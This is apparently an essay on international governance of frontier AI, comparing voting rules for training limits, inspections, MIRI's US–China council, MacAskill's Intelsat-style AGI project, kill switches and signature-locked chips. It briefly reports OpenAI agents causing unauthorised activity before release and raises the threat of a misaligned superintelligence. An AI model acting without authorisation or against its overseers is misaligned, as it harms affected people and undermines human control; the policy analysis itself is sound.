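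Only a few governments face this choice. Belfield estimated in 2024 that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies, because nobody else could afford the chips and power. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on just one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled dual-use nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield acknowledges that large savings from better algorithms, or training spread across many smaller data centers, would weaken both points.

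Other governments can see a large data center being built, but they cannot easily tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Even well-known companies may not disclose changes in their work immediately. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. Belfield describes a proposed check in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

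Training is reversible in principle, because a developer can stop a run and delete the weights, but someone may already have stolen a copy, and the engineers keep what they have learned. Models can also do damage before release. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Other states have no equivalent of counter-geoengineering. Training their own model does not cancel the first one, and sabotage can delay a run but risks escalation, as already described.

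Weitzman's model is right that the country keenest to host training runs determines how far the frontier advances, and that a government gives up little by permitting a run. Its weakest assumption here is that countries don't care about their position relative to each other. Members would have to vote before a run begins, based on its planned size and security measures. They could vote on what Belfield calls a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, which he proposes the developer submit to its national regulator. They should then vote again at agreed stages, because a promise made before training can't account for abilities that appear during it.

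A council might have to vote often on frontier training runs. Belfield wrote that each company could carry out such a run only once or twice a year, which would mean 5 to 20 votes a year for five to ten companies. The pace of releases in 2026 suggests there would be more, especially if later training of an existing model counts. To keep up, the council would probably have to approve a series of related runs at once, with a limit on their total size.

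### Controlled services

The June order showed that a developer can withdraw a controlled service very quickly and restore it later. This makes a mistaken approval much less serious than it would be for irreversible geoengineering. But some effects remain. An attacker who used the model to find a flaw still knows about it after the service closes, and customers who depended on the model may have lost weeks of work.

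A controlled service also does not give everyone the same level of access, since the developer can favor some users and exclude whole countries. A government that dislikes the service can try to ban it at home, but it cannot protect its people from attackers who use the service elsewhere, so part of the free-driver problem remains.

The choice of who can use a model creates rivalry between states. A model that only American firms can use to repair their systems gives the United States a temporary advantage over other countries. Members voting on a restricted release might agree that the model is safe enough but disagree about who should have it.

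A vote could come after release if suspension were easy. Weitzman's lopsided rule suits this case well. Three quarters of the members would have to approve a new service, but one quarter could suspend it after bad news. Because a small group of rivals might use suspensions to damage a competitor, suspensions could expire after two weeks unless a majority confirmed them. The US government took about that long to allow the first users back in June.

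### Published weights

Once a developer has a trained model, publishing the weights costs almost nothing and affects every country, and no later vote can recall them. Of the four acts, publication is the closest to Weitzman's model. It is also the closest to the unilateralist's curse, because a well-meaning developer may believe that open models mostly help defenders.

Other countries can repair the software that a published model could attack. That reduces the harm but takes time, and it would not help against every kind of misuse. They also cannot limit the rest of the world to a weaker version, because users can remove safeguards from a copy they control.

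Publishing a model also gives it to the publisher's rivals, so the publisher gains less than it would by keeping the model to itself, though it may still win users and influence. A country that is behind could also publish good models to reduce the leader's advantage. Its government might then support publication in a vote for reasons that have little to do with safety.

A group's power to prevent the publication of model weights depends on who is outside it. If outsiders are four months behind the leading closed models and publish their weights, a ban among members delays comparable open models by about four months. Members could use that time to repair their systems, so the ban might be worthwhile even though its effect would be temporary. But they should not approve a controlled service on the assumption that the same abilities will never become openly available.

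The vote on publication would have to come after independent tests of the finished model and before anyone outside the developer gets the weights. If the vote fails or does not take place, the weights should stay private. Publishing the weights should require a higher voting threshold than offering the model as a controlled service. The developer would need strong security while it waited, since a thief could publish the weights without approval.

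### Secret government use

A government with access to a frontier model can use it in secret for very little extra money. It might search foreign networks for flaws or plan military operations. If the weights are public, any government with enough chips can do the same. Existing AI laws largely exempt this kind of use, as the European examples showed.

Outsiders would find this work hard to detect because it can run in an ordinary data center. They might learn of it only from a leak or an attack, and even then might not know which state was responsible. The state can stop at any time, but nobody else can be sure that it has. It may also gain directly from another country's loss, for instance by stealing military plans.

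Weitzman's model fits this act poorly. Acting is cheap, but there is no common level that everyone can observe, and the actor may want the harm the vote is supposed to prevent. Other governments are likely to respond with their own secret projects, which makes this closer to an arms race than to free driving. A vote on each use would be useless because the state could choose not to report it.

States can agree in advance on general rules for secret use, such as the human involvement that Bessent described after Shenzhen. But a foreign inspector could rarely tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved the machine's recommendation within seconds. A binding vote would therefore have to come earlier, on the training run that produces the model, and would have to cover runs for military and intelligence agencies too. It is too late for such a vote on models that governments already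 have.

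## A United States–China council that decides by consensus

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban large AI training runs, including those for armies and intelligence agencies. The United States and China would be in charge, and each could block the other's proposals. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

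### The limits

Developers could train models freely below 10^22 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require permission and monitoring. The draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. People could keep using existing models of any size.

| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the ban |
|---|---|---|
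| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 0.01 |
| Ban begins | 10^24 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| About 30 models by 2025, the first being GPT-4 | over 10^25 | over 10 |
| California's definition of a frontier model | over 10^26 | over 100 |

The count of 30 models comes from MIRI's *Summary* (2026). A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, so the ban would affect many more developers than the few that can afford frontier runs.

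MIRI set the limits this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, and because it expects better algorithms to get more out of each FLOP in the year or two before an agreement could take effect. It is not committed to the exact numbers and says that even 10^24 would be a gamble.

To make secret training difficult, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

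### What happens when the two disagree

The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China. It would take all "proactive" decisions by consensus, so both would have to agree. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and test models day to day. Either council member could veto its decisions.

The draft's ban applies from the first day, so China could use its veto only to stop the council from relaxing the ban for everyone, not to exempt a Chinese run. If the council instead had to agree to each new ban, either country could veto bans on its own runs.

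The same rule affects other decisions very differently. The table follows the articles literally, and a few entries depend on how broadly one reads "proactive".

| Decision | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Raise the 10^24 limit | The limit stays |
| Lower the 10^24 limit | The limit stays, after at most a temporary cut |
| Start a run between 10^22 and 10^24 | The run does not start |
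| Pause a run already under way | The run continues |
| Inspect a suspected site | No inspection |
| Find that a state broke the agreement | No finding |
| Use force against a superintelligence project | A state can act alone |

When the two countries disagree, the council therefore can't approve a new or larger training run, which is the cautious outcome, but it also can't stop or inspect a run, which protects whoever is under suspicion.

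### Raising the limit

If the United States wanted to allow training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP, the technical body could propose the change, but China could veto it. Amending the agreement would also require China's consent. The technical body can exempt particular uses it considers safe, such as medical technology, and can let an exempt run exceed 10^24 FLOP, but China could veto that too.

Consensus is a sensible rule for this decision. If too much AI training is worse than too little, Weitzman's theorem also implies that raising the limit should require both countries' votes.

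The drawback is that the more pessimistic government decides how long the halt lasts. MIRI's researchers suggest conditions for ending it, including a record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) over several years. But the articles don't oblige either government to agree once those conditions are met, so one of them could hold out for concessions on trade or Taiwan.

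### Lowering the limit

MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have needed 10^26 at the start. The true rate may be much faster. A MIRI analysis published in December 2025 suggested that the computation needed to match existing models might fall 60-fold a year, in which case the same change would take just over a year.

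The draft would restrict research on better algorithms and more efficient chips to slow this down. Monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list. MIRI still expects some progress despite these limits, and the technical body would test new models to look for it.

If the tests showed that the limit had become too high, and waiting to change it would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days. Keeping the lower limit after that would require the council's approval, and an American or Chinese veto would restore the old limit. The draft does not specify whether the head could then issue the same change again.

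The inspectors' power to refuse runs would reduce the effect of a deadlock over the 10^24 limit. Every run above 10^22 needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so if China could not get the limit lowered, its inspectors could still refuse each run between the two thresholds. But below 10^22, developers don't have to report a run or ask permission, and nobody checks their methods. If runs of that size became dangerous, either country could block the council from lowering the monitoring threshold to cover them.

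Weitzman's lopsided rule would need only one of the two votes to lower a limit. Under the earlier model of mistaken judgements, if each government is right 84 percent of the time, the two rules perform roughly as follows.

| Votes needed to lower the limit | A necessary cut passes | An unnecessary cut passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 71% | 3% |
| Either one | 97% | 29% |

If the two situations are equally common, the one-vote rule is better whenever missing a necessary cut does more harm than making an unnecessary one. MIRI clearly thinks a missed cut does more harm. A government might abuse the rule to hurt a rival's AI industry, although the cut would apply to its own developers too. A cut made by one member could expire after a year unless the other agreed to extend it.

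The same problem affects runs that have already begun. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying behavior, but the draft lets either council member veto that order, including the country hosting the run. Both governments would thus have to approve a run before it started, but either could then block a pause. It would be safer to let either government enforce one.

### Inspecting a council member

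Suppose the United States suspects that China is training a model at an undeclared site. The United States could ask China to explain, and China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer were unsatisfactory, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection.

Under Article X, a challenge inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council". No article excludes the accused state from that decision, so either China or the United States could block an inspection of itself. MIRI says it modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty gives the accused state no vote and lets an inspection go ahead by default. Other members of the AI agreement would have no vote on inspections of their own sites, though the United States or China could block one to protect an ally.

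If the council approved the inspection, China would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Both the accuser and the accused would have to accept the team's members, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

A country that vetoes a challenge inspection could still be caught cheating in other ways. Continuous monitoring of declared data centers would need no separate vote, both countries would use satellites and spies, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. But challenge inspections are mainly useful for undeclared sites, where a secret run is most likely to be. A veto would look suspicious but wouldn't prove much, because a government might also veto an inspection to protect an ordinary military secret.

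The council has the same difficulty in judging disputes. It could order a violator to give up chips or accept more monitoring, and could call for sanctions, but if the violator were the United States or China, these decisions would need its consent. MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but it is hard to see how a council of two could be neutral when one member is the accused.

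Barring the accused country from voting would leave the accuser to decide alone. That seems acceptable for inspections, because the draft already limits their number. Each country could have the right to a fixed number of inspections a year without asking the council.

### Military uses and withdrawal

The draft has no security exception for training. A ministry of defence would need the same permission as a company for a run above 10^22 FLOP, and could not exceed 10^24 without an exemption. Inspections of sensitive sites would rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. This is a better compromise than exempting military runs altogether, which the European agreements largely do. MIRI's researchers admit that other members might consider the special treatment of sensitive sites unfair.

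Armies could keep using the models they already had. The draft does little about secret cyberattacks that use existing AI, although MIRI's suggested first step towards an agreement includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

A government could leave on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

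These terms would prevent a state from preparing a run as a member and starting it on the day it left, but only if the state obeyed them. A government that left in order to race would have a strong incentive to keep its chips. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty. Their draft therefore allows members to use force against a state that has left if credible evidence shows it is working towards superintelligence.

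### Force without a vote

Any member of the agreement, even one without a council seat, could take what the draft calls Protective Actions against a project to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. It would have to announce its target, its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

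Under Article II, an unauthorised run that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. This provides the clear trigger that MIRI found missing from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage. The trigger is also very low, since a run costing two million dollars could meet it, although the response would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

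The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because the state that acts decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, so a single mistaken government could attack a harmless site. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

Requiring the council's consent before a strike would not work either, since China and the United States could each veto strikes on their own data centers. MIRI's researchers argue that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. So for the two countries that matter most, the final safeguard is each one's willingness to attack the other, much as it would be without a council.

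### Why the council is so small

MIRI's researchers want rule changes to need the agreement of as few governments as possible. They also think the council should reflect who has power over AI. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They expect other countries with significant power or influence over AI development to join.

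Each new member would make consensus harder, and the earlier figures for five states show how many good proposals a unanimity rule blocks. A rule of four votes out of five would block far fewer, but it would let the other four outvote the United States or China, which neither is likely to accept. A larger council could require the votes of both countries and a majority of the rest to raise a limit, but fewer votes to lower one.

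Under the draft agreement, an amendment would take effect for all members once the United States and China agreed to it. Other members could recommend amendments and attend some discussions by invitation. They would also have representatives in the division that defines forbidden research, but either the United States or China could veto its definitions.

Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines for making them, and would still be subject to Protective Actions. This gives them a strong reason to join, but it is closer to pressure than consent. Without that pressure, a single country still racing to develop AI could put everyone at risk. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter such a country without worldwide membership.

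A proposal by eva b would start with middle powers instead. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and imports of AI services from non-members, to press the superpowers and others to join. The proposal could use MIRI's rules for training, chips and research, so it differs mainly in who starts the agreement. Middle powers have more reason than the United States or China to want a vote for everyone, but less ability to stop a frontier run.

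### Deadlock and political will

A council that can't agree on a new limit may also fail to agree on a budget or on a head for the technical body, since both decisions need consensus. The head serves for four years, and a government that disliked strict enforcement could refuse to approve a successor, as the United States did with the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization. Keeping the old budget and the current head in place until the council agreed on new ones would reduce this danger.

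A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its limits thinks 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 27 hours, might be enough to build superintelligence. No government could realistically police every chip that powerful, so the commenter wants a plan that does not require it. If the commenter is right, no voting rule for large training runs would be sufficient. MIRI's researchers accept that a new kind of AI needing far less computation would undermine their agreement, which is one reason they also want to restrict research.

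Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that appeared shortly before the draft, argues that traditional arms control suits advanced AI poorly. MIRI's researchers borrow heavily from arms control treaties but also see limits to the comparison. In *The Coalition* (2025), they compare their plan to a defensive military alliance between former rivals facing an urgent common threat.

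That comparison holds only if both governments see the threat. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, points out that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders too. A government that believed this would have little to gain by cheating. But one that expected to control the system might see the agreement mainly as a way to hold its country back. MIRI's researchers say the United States would give up its technological lead. China might instead fear that the ban would preserve that lead by stopping it from training models to match the ones American companies already had.

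MIRI's researchers wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. In 2026 MIRI argued that many policies lack political support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly provides it. That is true of some policies, but it does not make a halt likely. In November 2026, Trump still opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

The agreement could also come in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint promises and limited sharing of information, then set up secure channels and notify each other before major training runs. They would agree to binding limits after testing ways to verify compliance. The AI incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but advance notice of training runs would require them to share much more.

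## A joint AI project with weighted votes

MIRI's council would divide control equally between the United States and China. The United States and its allies could instead build advanced AI together, with more votes for the countries that invest more. The philosopher William MacAskill sketched such a project in January 2026. He modelled it on Intelsat, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites.

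### Intelsat's first voting rule

Each Intelsat member had a quota, which set both its share of the costs and its number of votes. The United States had 61 of the 100 votes and Britain came next with 8.4, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). (Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, gives the American share as 60.1 percent, but the treaty's quotas add up to 100 only if the American share is 61.) Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international and long domestic telephone traffic. Including domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, raised the American share.

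The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. But fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, required at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. The United States therefore needed at least 12.5 of the other 39 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so it also needed some European support.

After 60 days without a decision, the requirement fell to 8.5 for the main steps in building the first global system. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan could then go ahead even if every European member objected, so European governments could delay a launch but not stop it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, so the votes probably mattered mainly as bargaining power.

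### How the American share fell

The 1964 agreement limited new members to 17 percent of the quotas, which kept the American share above 50 percent. But it was temporary and promised negotiations on permanent terms, and European governments expected to bargain from a stronger position once their technology had improved. The United States accepted temporary terms because it cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite.

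The members aimed to have permanent terms in force by January 1970 but took until February 1973. The old rules applied until then, so the delay let the United States keep its majority for three more years.

The permanent agreement, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), based each member's votes on how much it used the satellites. No governor on the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision without three allies.

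By the mid-1990s the American share of Intelsat was 19 percent, still the largest, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The United States stayed in Intelsat long after losing its majority, until the members privatised the organisation in 2001.

However, the permanent agreement contained the national security exemption, so members could keep their own military satellites. Even a member planning a separate commercial system only had to consult Intelsat, which could respond with recommendations. Members voted only on the satellites they owned together. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a dominant country may share control of a commercial system, but much weaker evidence that it would give up the right to build its own.

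### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's plan and a draft treaty. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

The project would have nine founding states. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important suppliers to the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

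Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty limits outside training runs to 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model and a thousand times MIRI's proposed limit. A member could exceed this limit only with the project's approval and with checks that the model could do little to automate AI research. Unlike Intelsat's permanent agreement, the draft has no exemption for national security.

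Votes would follow equity, the ownership shares in the project.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other investors, including companies | 23% |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had neither exceeded the training limit without permission nor attacked members. Half of the 10 percent would be divided equally among such countries, and the other half by population.

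Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions include deploying a model, publishing its weights and setting the basic rules for its behavior. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

### What the votes would give each side

If all the equity carried votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. It could also block every major decision, because everyone else would have only 48 percent.

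To pass a major decision, the United States would need support from five other founders and another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. If the eight other founders had equal shares, five of them would bring 9.4 points, and the remaining 5.3 would have to come from elsewhere. All eight would bring exactly 15 points, barely enough to pass the decision. If one founder with more than a third of a point refused, the others would need votes from outside the founding group.

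Any four founders could block a major decision, however few votes they had, so New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Japan's. This rule is the allies' main protection, since their 15 percent of the votes could not block anything without it.

Countries outside the founding group could hold at most 33 percent of the votes, and blocking a major decision would require more than 33.3 percent. So even if they all voted together, they could not stop anything the nine founders agreed on.

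Company investment would raise the American share of the votes, because equity held by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the American share would rise to 67.5 percent, giving the United States a two-thirds majority by itself. MacAskill's main proposal would still require the support of five other founders. The draft treaty leaves out that requirement, so under its wording the United States could in this case make every decision alone.

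The 1964 rule would avoid this problem. If a major decision needed 15 points beyond the largest member's votes, the United States would need allies however large a stake companies bought. The table compares the three arrangements, again assuming that all equity in MacAskill's project carries votes.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | MacAskill's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first | At most 40% | 52% |
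| Can the United States decide ordinary matters alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extra votes it needs for important decisions | 12.5 points, sometimes 8.5 | At least 26.7 points, from three or more governors | 14.7 points, and five other founders |
| Can it block important decisions alone? | Yes | No | Yes |

### Who decides on training

Training runs are not on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore start one of the project's own runs by simple majority. It could also approve a run by an American company outside the project and refuse one by a British company. The draft also lets the project change the 10^27 limit, apparently by the same majority.

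The other members could not vote to stop a run either, because together they would have only 48 percent. They also could not vote to punish the United States for breaking the ban on outside training, because enforcement is a major decision, which the United States could block.

The allies would have some indirect influence. Choosing the company that does the work is a major decision, and two thirds of the votes must approve a "responsible scaling policy", which would tie further development to safety measures. This policy could require tests before each larger run. But the draft doesn't specify whether training must wait if members cannot agree on a policy. If training can proceed without one, the United States could reject every strict policy and continue training.

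This gap is serious because OpenAI's agents caused trouble in 2026 before the models were released. The simplest remedy would be to make every run above a certain size a major decision. Stopping a run should take fewer votes than starting one, as in Weitzman's rule for the sunshade. But the United States would then lose its freedom to train whenever it wanted, and that freedom may be one of its reasons for joining.

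### Shutdown controls and divided weights

If the other founders voted against deploying a model, the United States might try to take over the project's data centers and deploy it anyway. As physical safeguards, MacAskill proposes putting half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding states, and giving the leaders of all nine founding states access to "kill switches" that shut the data centers down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that six founders would have to agree to unlock them.

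MacAskill does not specify how many founders it would take to use the kill switches, and the number matters a great deal. The following results assume that each founder judges a run correctly 84 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of five states, and that the founders' errors are independent.

| Founders needed to shut a run down | Good run stopped by mistake | Harmful run stopped |
|---|---|---|
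| 1 of 9 | 79% | over 99.99% |
| 4 of 9 | 4% | 99.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.1% | 96% |

If any one founder could stop the project alone, the most pessimistic government would usually do so. Requiring four founders seems better, and it would match the number that can block a major decision. The allies could then enforce their refusal themselves, without asking the United States to comply.

MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one way to divide control of the weights. A computer draws a random curve, the graph of a polynomial of degree five, and uses its height at zero as the secret key. Each founder receives a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole curve and therefore the key, but five points fit every possible key equally well.

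With this arrangement, a government that defied a vote would have data centers but no usable model, so it would gain less by cheating.

A government could still get around these controls. The project has to unlock the weights to run the model, and a government that controls the building might copy them then. The United States could also train a replacement. If it used only the half of the chips that are on its territory, a run planned for three months would take about six. The United States already has legal power over American developers, as Anthropic's compliance with the June order showed.

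The lock also doesn't match the voting rule, because six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without the United States, even though the United States can block the decision to deploy them. A separate American key would fix this but would give the United States a veto over any use of the model.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches on its data centers. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The United States' allies could then weaken an American takeover but not stop it.

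### Why the United States might join

The United States faced little foreign pressure to share control of Intelsat. European governments considered building a rival system but lacked the technology. The United States chose to share control because it wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and because it wanted to prevent AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from controlling satellite communications.

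According to Forethought, allies could help an AI project by sharing the cost, supplying researchers and guaranteeing deliveries of chips and chipmaking machines. They could also threaten to withhold those machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep most of the control.

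American dependence on foreign suppliers is the allies' strongest argument. The United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for the most advanced chips, whereas it could have built the satellites alone. But its allies would lose much of this leverage once it had enough chips to build AGI. They would therefore need working shutdown controls before they helped build the data centers.

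The promise of later negotiations may be worth less to the allies than it was to Intelsat's European members in 1964. MacAskill's draft is also temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The Europeans could expect to catch up while they waited, but if AGI gives its controller a lasting lead, the allies could lose all their bargaining power within those five years. It would be safer for them to settle the permanent terms before the project builds AGI.

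### China and everyone else

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would not accept it. China could still invest as an ordinary member. He leaves Taiwan out too, to make China's investment more likely. Rejecting a willing applicant would be a major decision, so the United States could not do it alone.

But China would have little reason to join on these terms. Even if it bought the whole 23 percent for sale, it could not block a major decision backed by the founders, and it would have to stop its own frontier training. It would be accepting decisions made by the United States and a group made up mostly of American allies.

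If China stayed out, the project would face a competitor. MacAskill proposes funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. He expects this to bring AGI sooner but thinks the extra control is worth it. He estimates that the largest run could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

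A pause of even a few months could be very useful if AI began to improve itself quickly. But a project openly trying to get decisively ahead could give China a reason to speed up or to sabotage it, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts. The members might then feel unable to use the pause they had worked to secure.

The plan offers other countries benefits in exchange for restraint. Those in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that the project's members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that trained large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. These terms might persuade a country with no frontier developers, because it would give up little, but China would be giving up its own chance to lead.

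The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's people. If every country were in good standing, India would receive about 1 percent of the votes from the reserved equity. MacAskill calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of humanity, but thinks a broader one may not be feasible. A UN-led project would have more legitimacy, but he expects it would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and risk deadlock in the Security Council.

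### Secrets, speed and concentrated power

Sharing a project among nine governments gives spies more targets. US export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from American military satellites, and AGI would have much greater military value. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founders. The Five Eyes countries are used to sharing secrets, but the other four founders would need similar arrangements. However, a single project with government protection might be easier to defend than several competing companies.

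A shared project could also be slow. The American majority is meant to keep ordinary decisions quick, but it does so by excluding the allies from them. Setting up the project could cause even longer delays. Intelsat's members signed their agreement two years after the US Congress passed the law behind it. That was fast for a treaty, partly because the United States left out the UN and developing countries, which it expected to demand equal votes. But two years is several times longer than recent estimates of the American lead in AI.

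Intelsat's 60-day rule might help with budgets or construction contracts. It would be a bad model for an irreversible step like publishing a model's weights, because supporters could wait until they needed fewer votes.

A successful project would have a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology, and one country would hold more than half of the votes. MacAskill replies that a coalition of democracies would demand checks on its leading member, and that the alternative may be an American project with no foreign checks. His draft would also call for rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Writing those rules would be a major decision, so the United States could not do it alone if the founders' requirement applied.

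MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives but is not confident it would be better than well-regulated private companies. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, and says he doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of research. He has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, and now thinks it more likely that self-improving AI software will advance less dramatically than he had feared and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, there is less need for a monopoly that can pause development, but other countries would still have no vote on the risks those companies take.

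## AI chips that need several states' signatures

MacAskill's project would lock the weights of its own models. Onni Aarne and James Petrie, in work for the British research agency ARIA, proposed a similar lock for AI chips. Their 2025 paper *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that limit what their owners can train and that accept new limits only when enough states have signed them. A government that lost a vote could not simply ignore the result, because its own chips would enforce it.

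### Signing, installing and expiring

Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the chip would pass through this second processor, which could count the FLOP in a training run and stop the run at an agreed limit. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the device's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the processor could also require several states' approval for a single large run, which would let states vote on individual projects.

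Changing a rule would take five steps:

1. A state proposes an update to the processors' software, for example one that lowers the training limit from 10^27 FLOP to 10^26.
2. The states that agree each sign the update with a secret cryptographic key. Every device holds the matching public keys, so it can check a signature but cannot produce one.
3. The chips' owner loads the update. The processor counts the valid signatures from different states and accepts the update only if there are enough. The owner can deliver the file by hand, so the chips need no internet connection.
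4. An internal clock counts down the update's lifetime, perhaps three months.
5. Before time runs out, the states sign either a new update or an extension of the current one. If they do neither, the chips lock.

An owner can put off installing a stricter rule until the old one expires. If rules last three months, a state that loses a vote could finish a fairly long training run before the stricter rule takes effect. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with a lifetime of about a month so that states can correct early mistakes quickly. But shorter lifetimes require more votes, which create more chances for deadlock.

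The number of signatures required could depend on the type of update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the proposal's technical volume, suggests a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update could also change who signs later updates, which is a serious danger for a minority. If six signatures out of nine were enough for every update, six states could remove the other three states' keys. Changes to the voting rule should therefore need the highest threshold.

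### All approvers, or k of n

Aarne and Petrie concentrate on a version in which a small set of major states or blocs act as "approvers", and all of them must sign. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver. Requiring every signature makes it hard for any group to use the chips for its own political ends, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver limit how strict the rules can become. Adding approvers makes this problem worse, since a larger group is likely to include someone more tolerant, and it slows every decision.

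The same rule lets the most cautious approver decide how far the limits can be loosened. Suppose three approvers prefer training limits of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and vote on one tenfold change at a time.

| Limit at the start | Final limit if all three must sign | Final limit if two of three must sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 10^27 | 10^26 |
| 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |

If all the approvers must sign, the final limit depends on the starting limit, so the first set of rules would matter more than any later vote. With two signatures out of three, the approvers reach the middle one of their three preferred limits, whether the starting limit is above or below it.

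The alternative is to require k votes out of n, with some states perhaps holding several votes. A state with n − k + 1 votes can block an update alone, which is four votes when the threshold is six out of nine.

If the United States and China each demanded those four votes, only one would be left for everyone else. That vote could never change a result, because the two countries could pass any update together and neither could pass one without the other. A threshold of seven would work better. Each country would then need only three votes to block an update, and the two together would need at least one of the other three votes to pass one.

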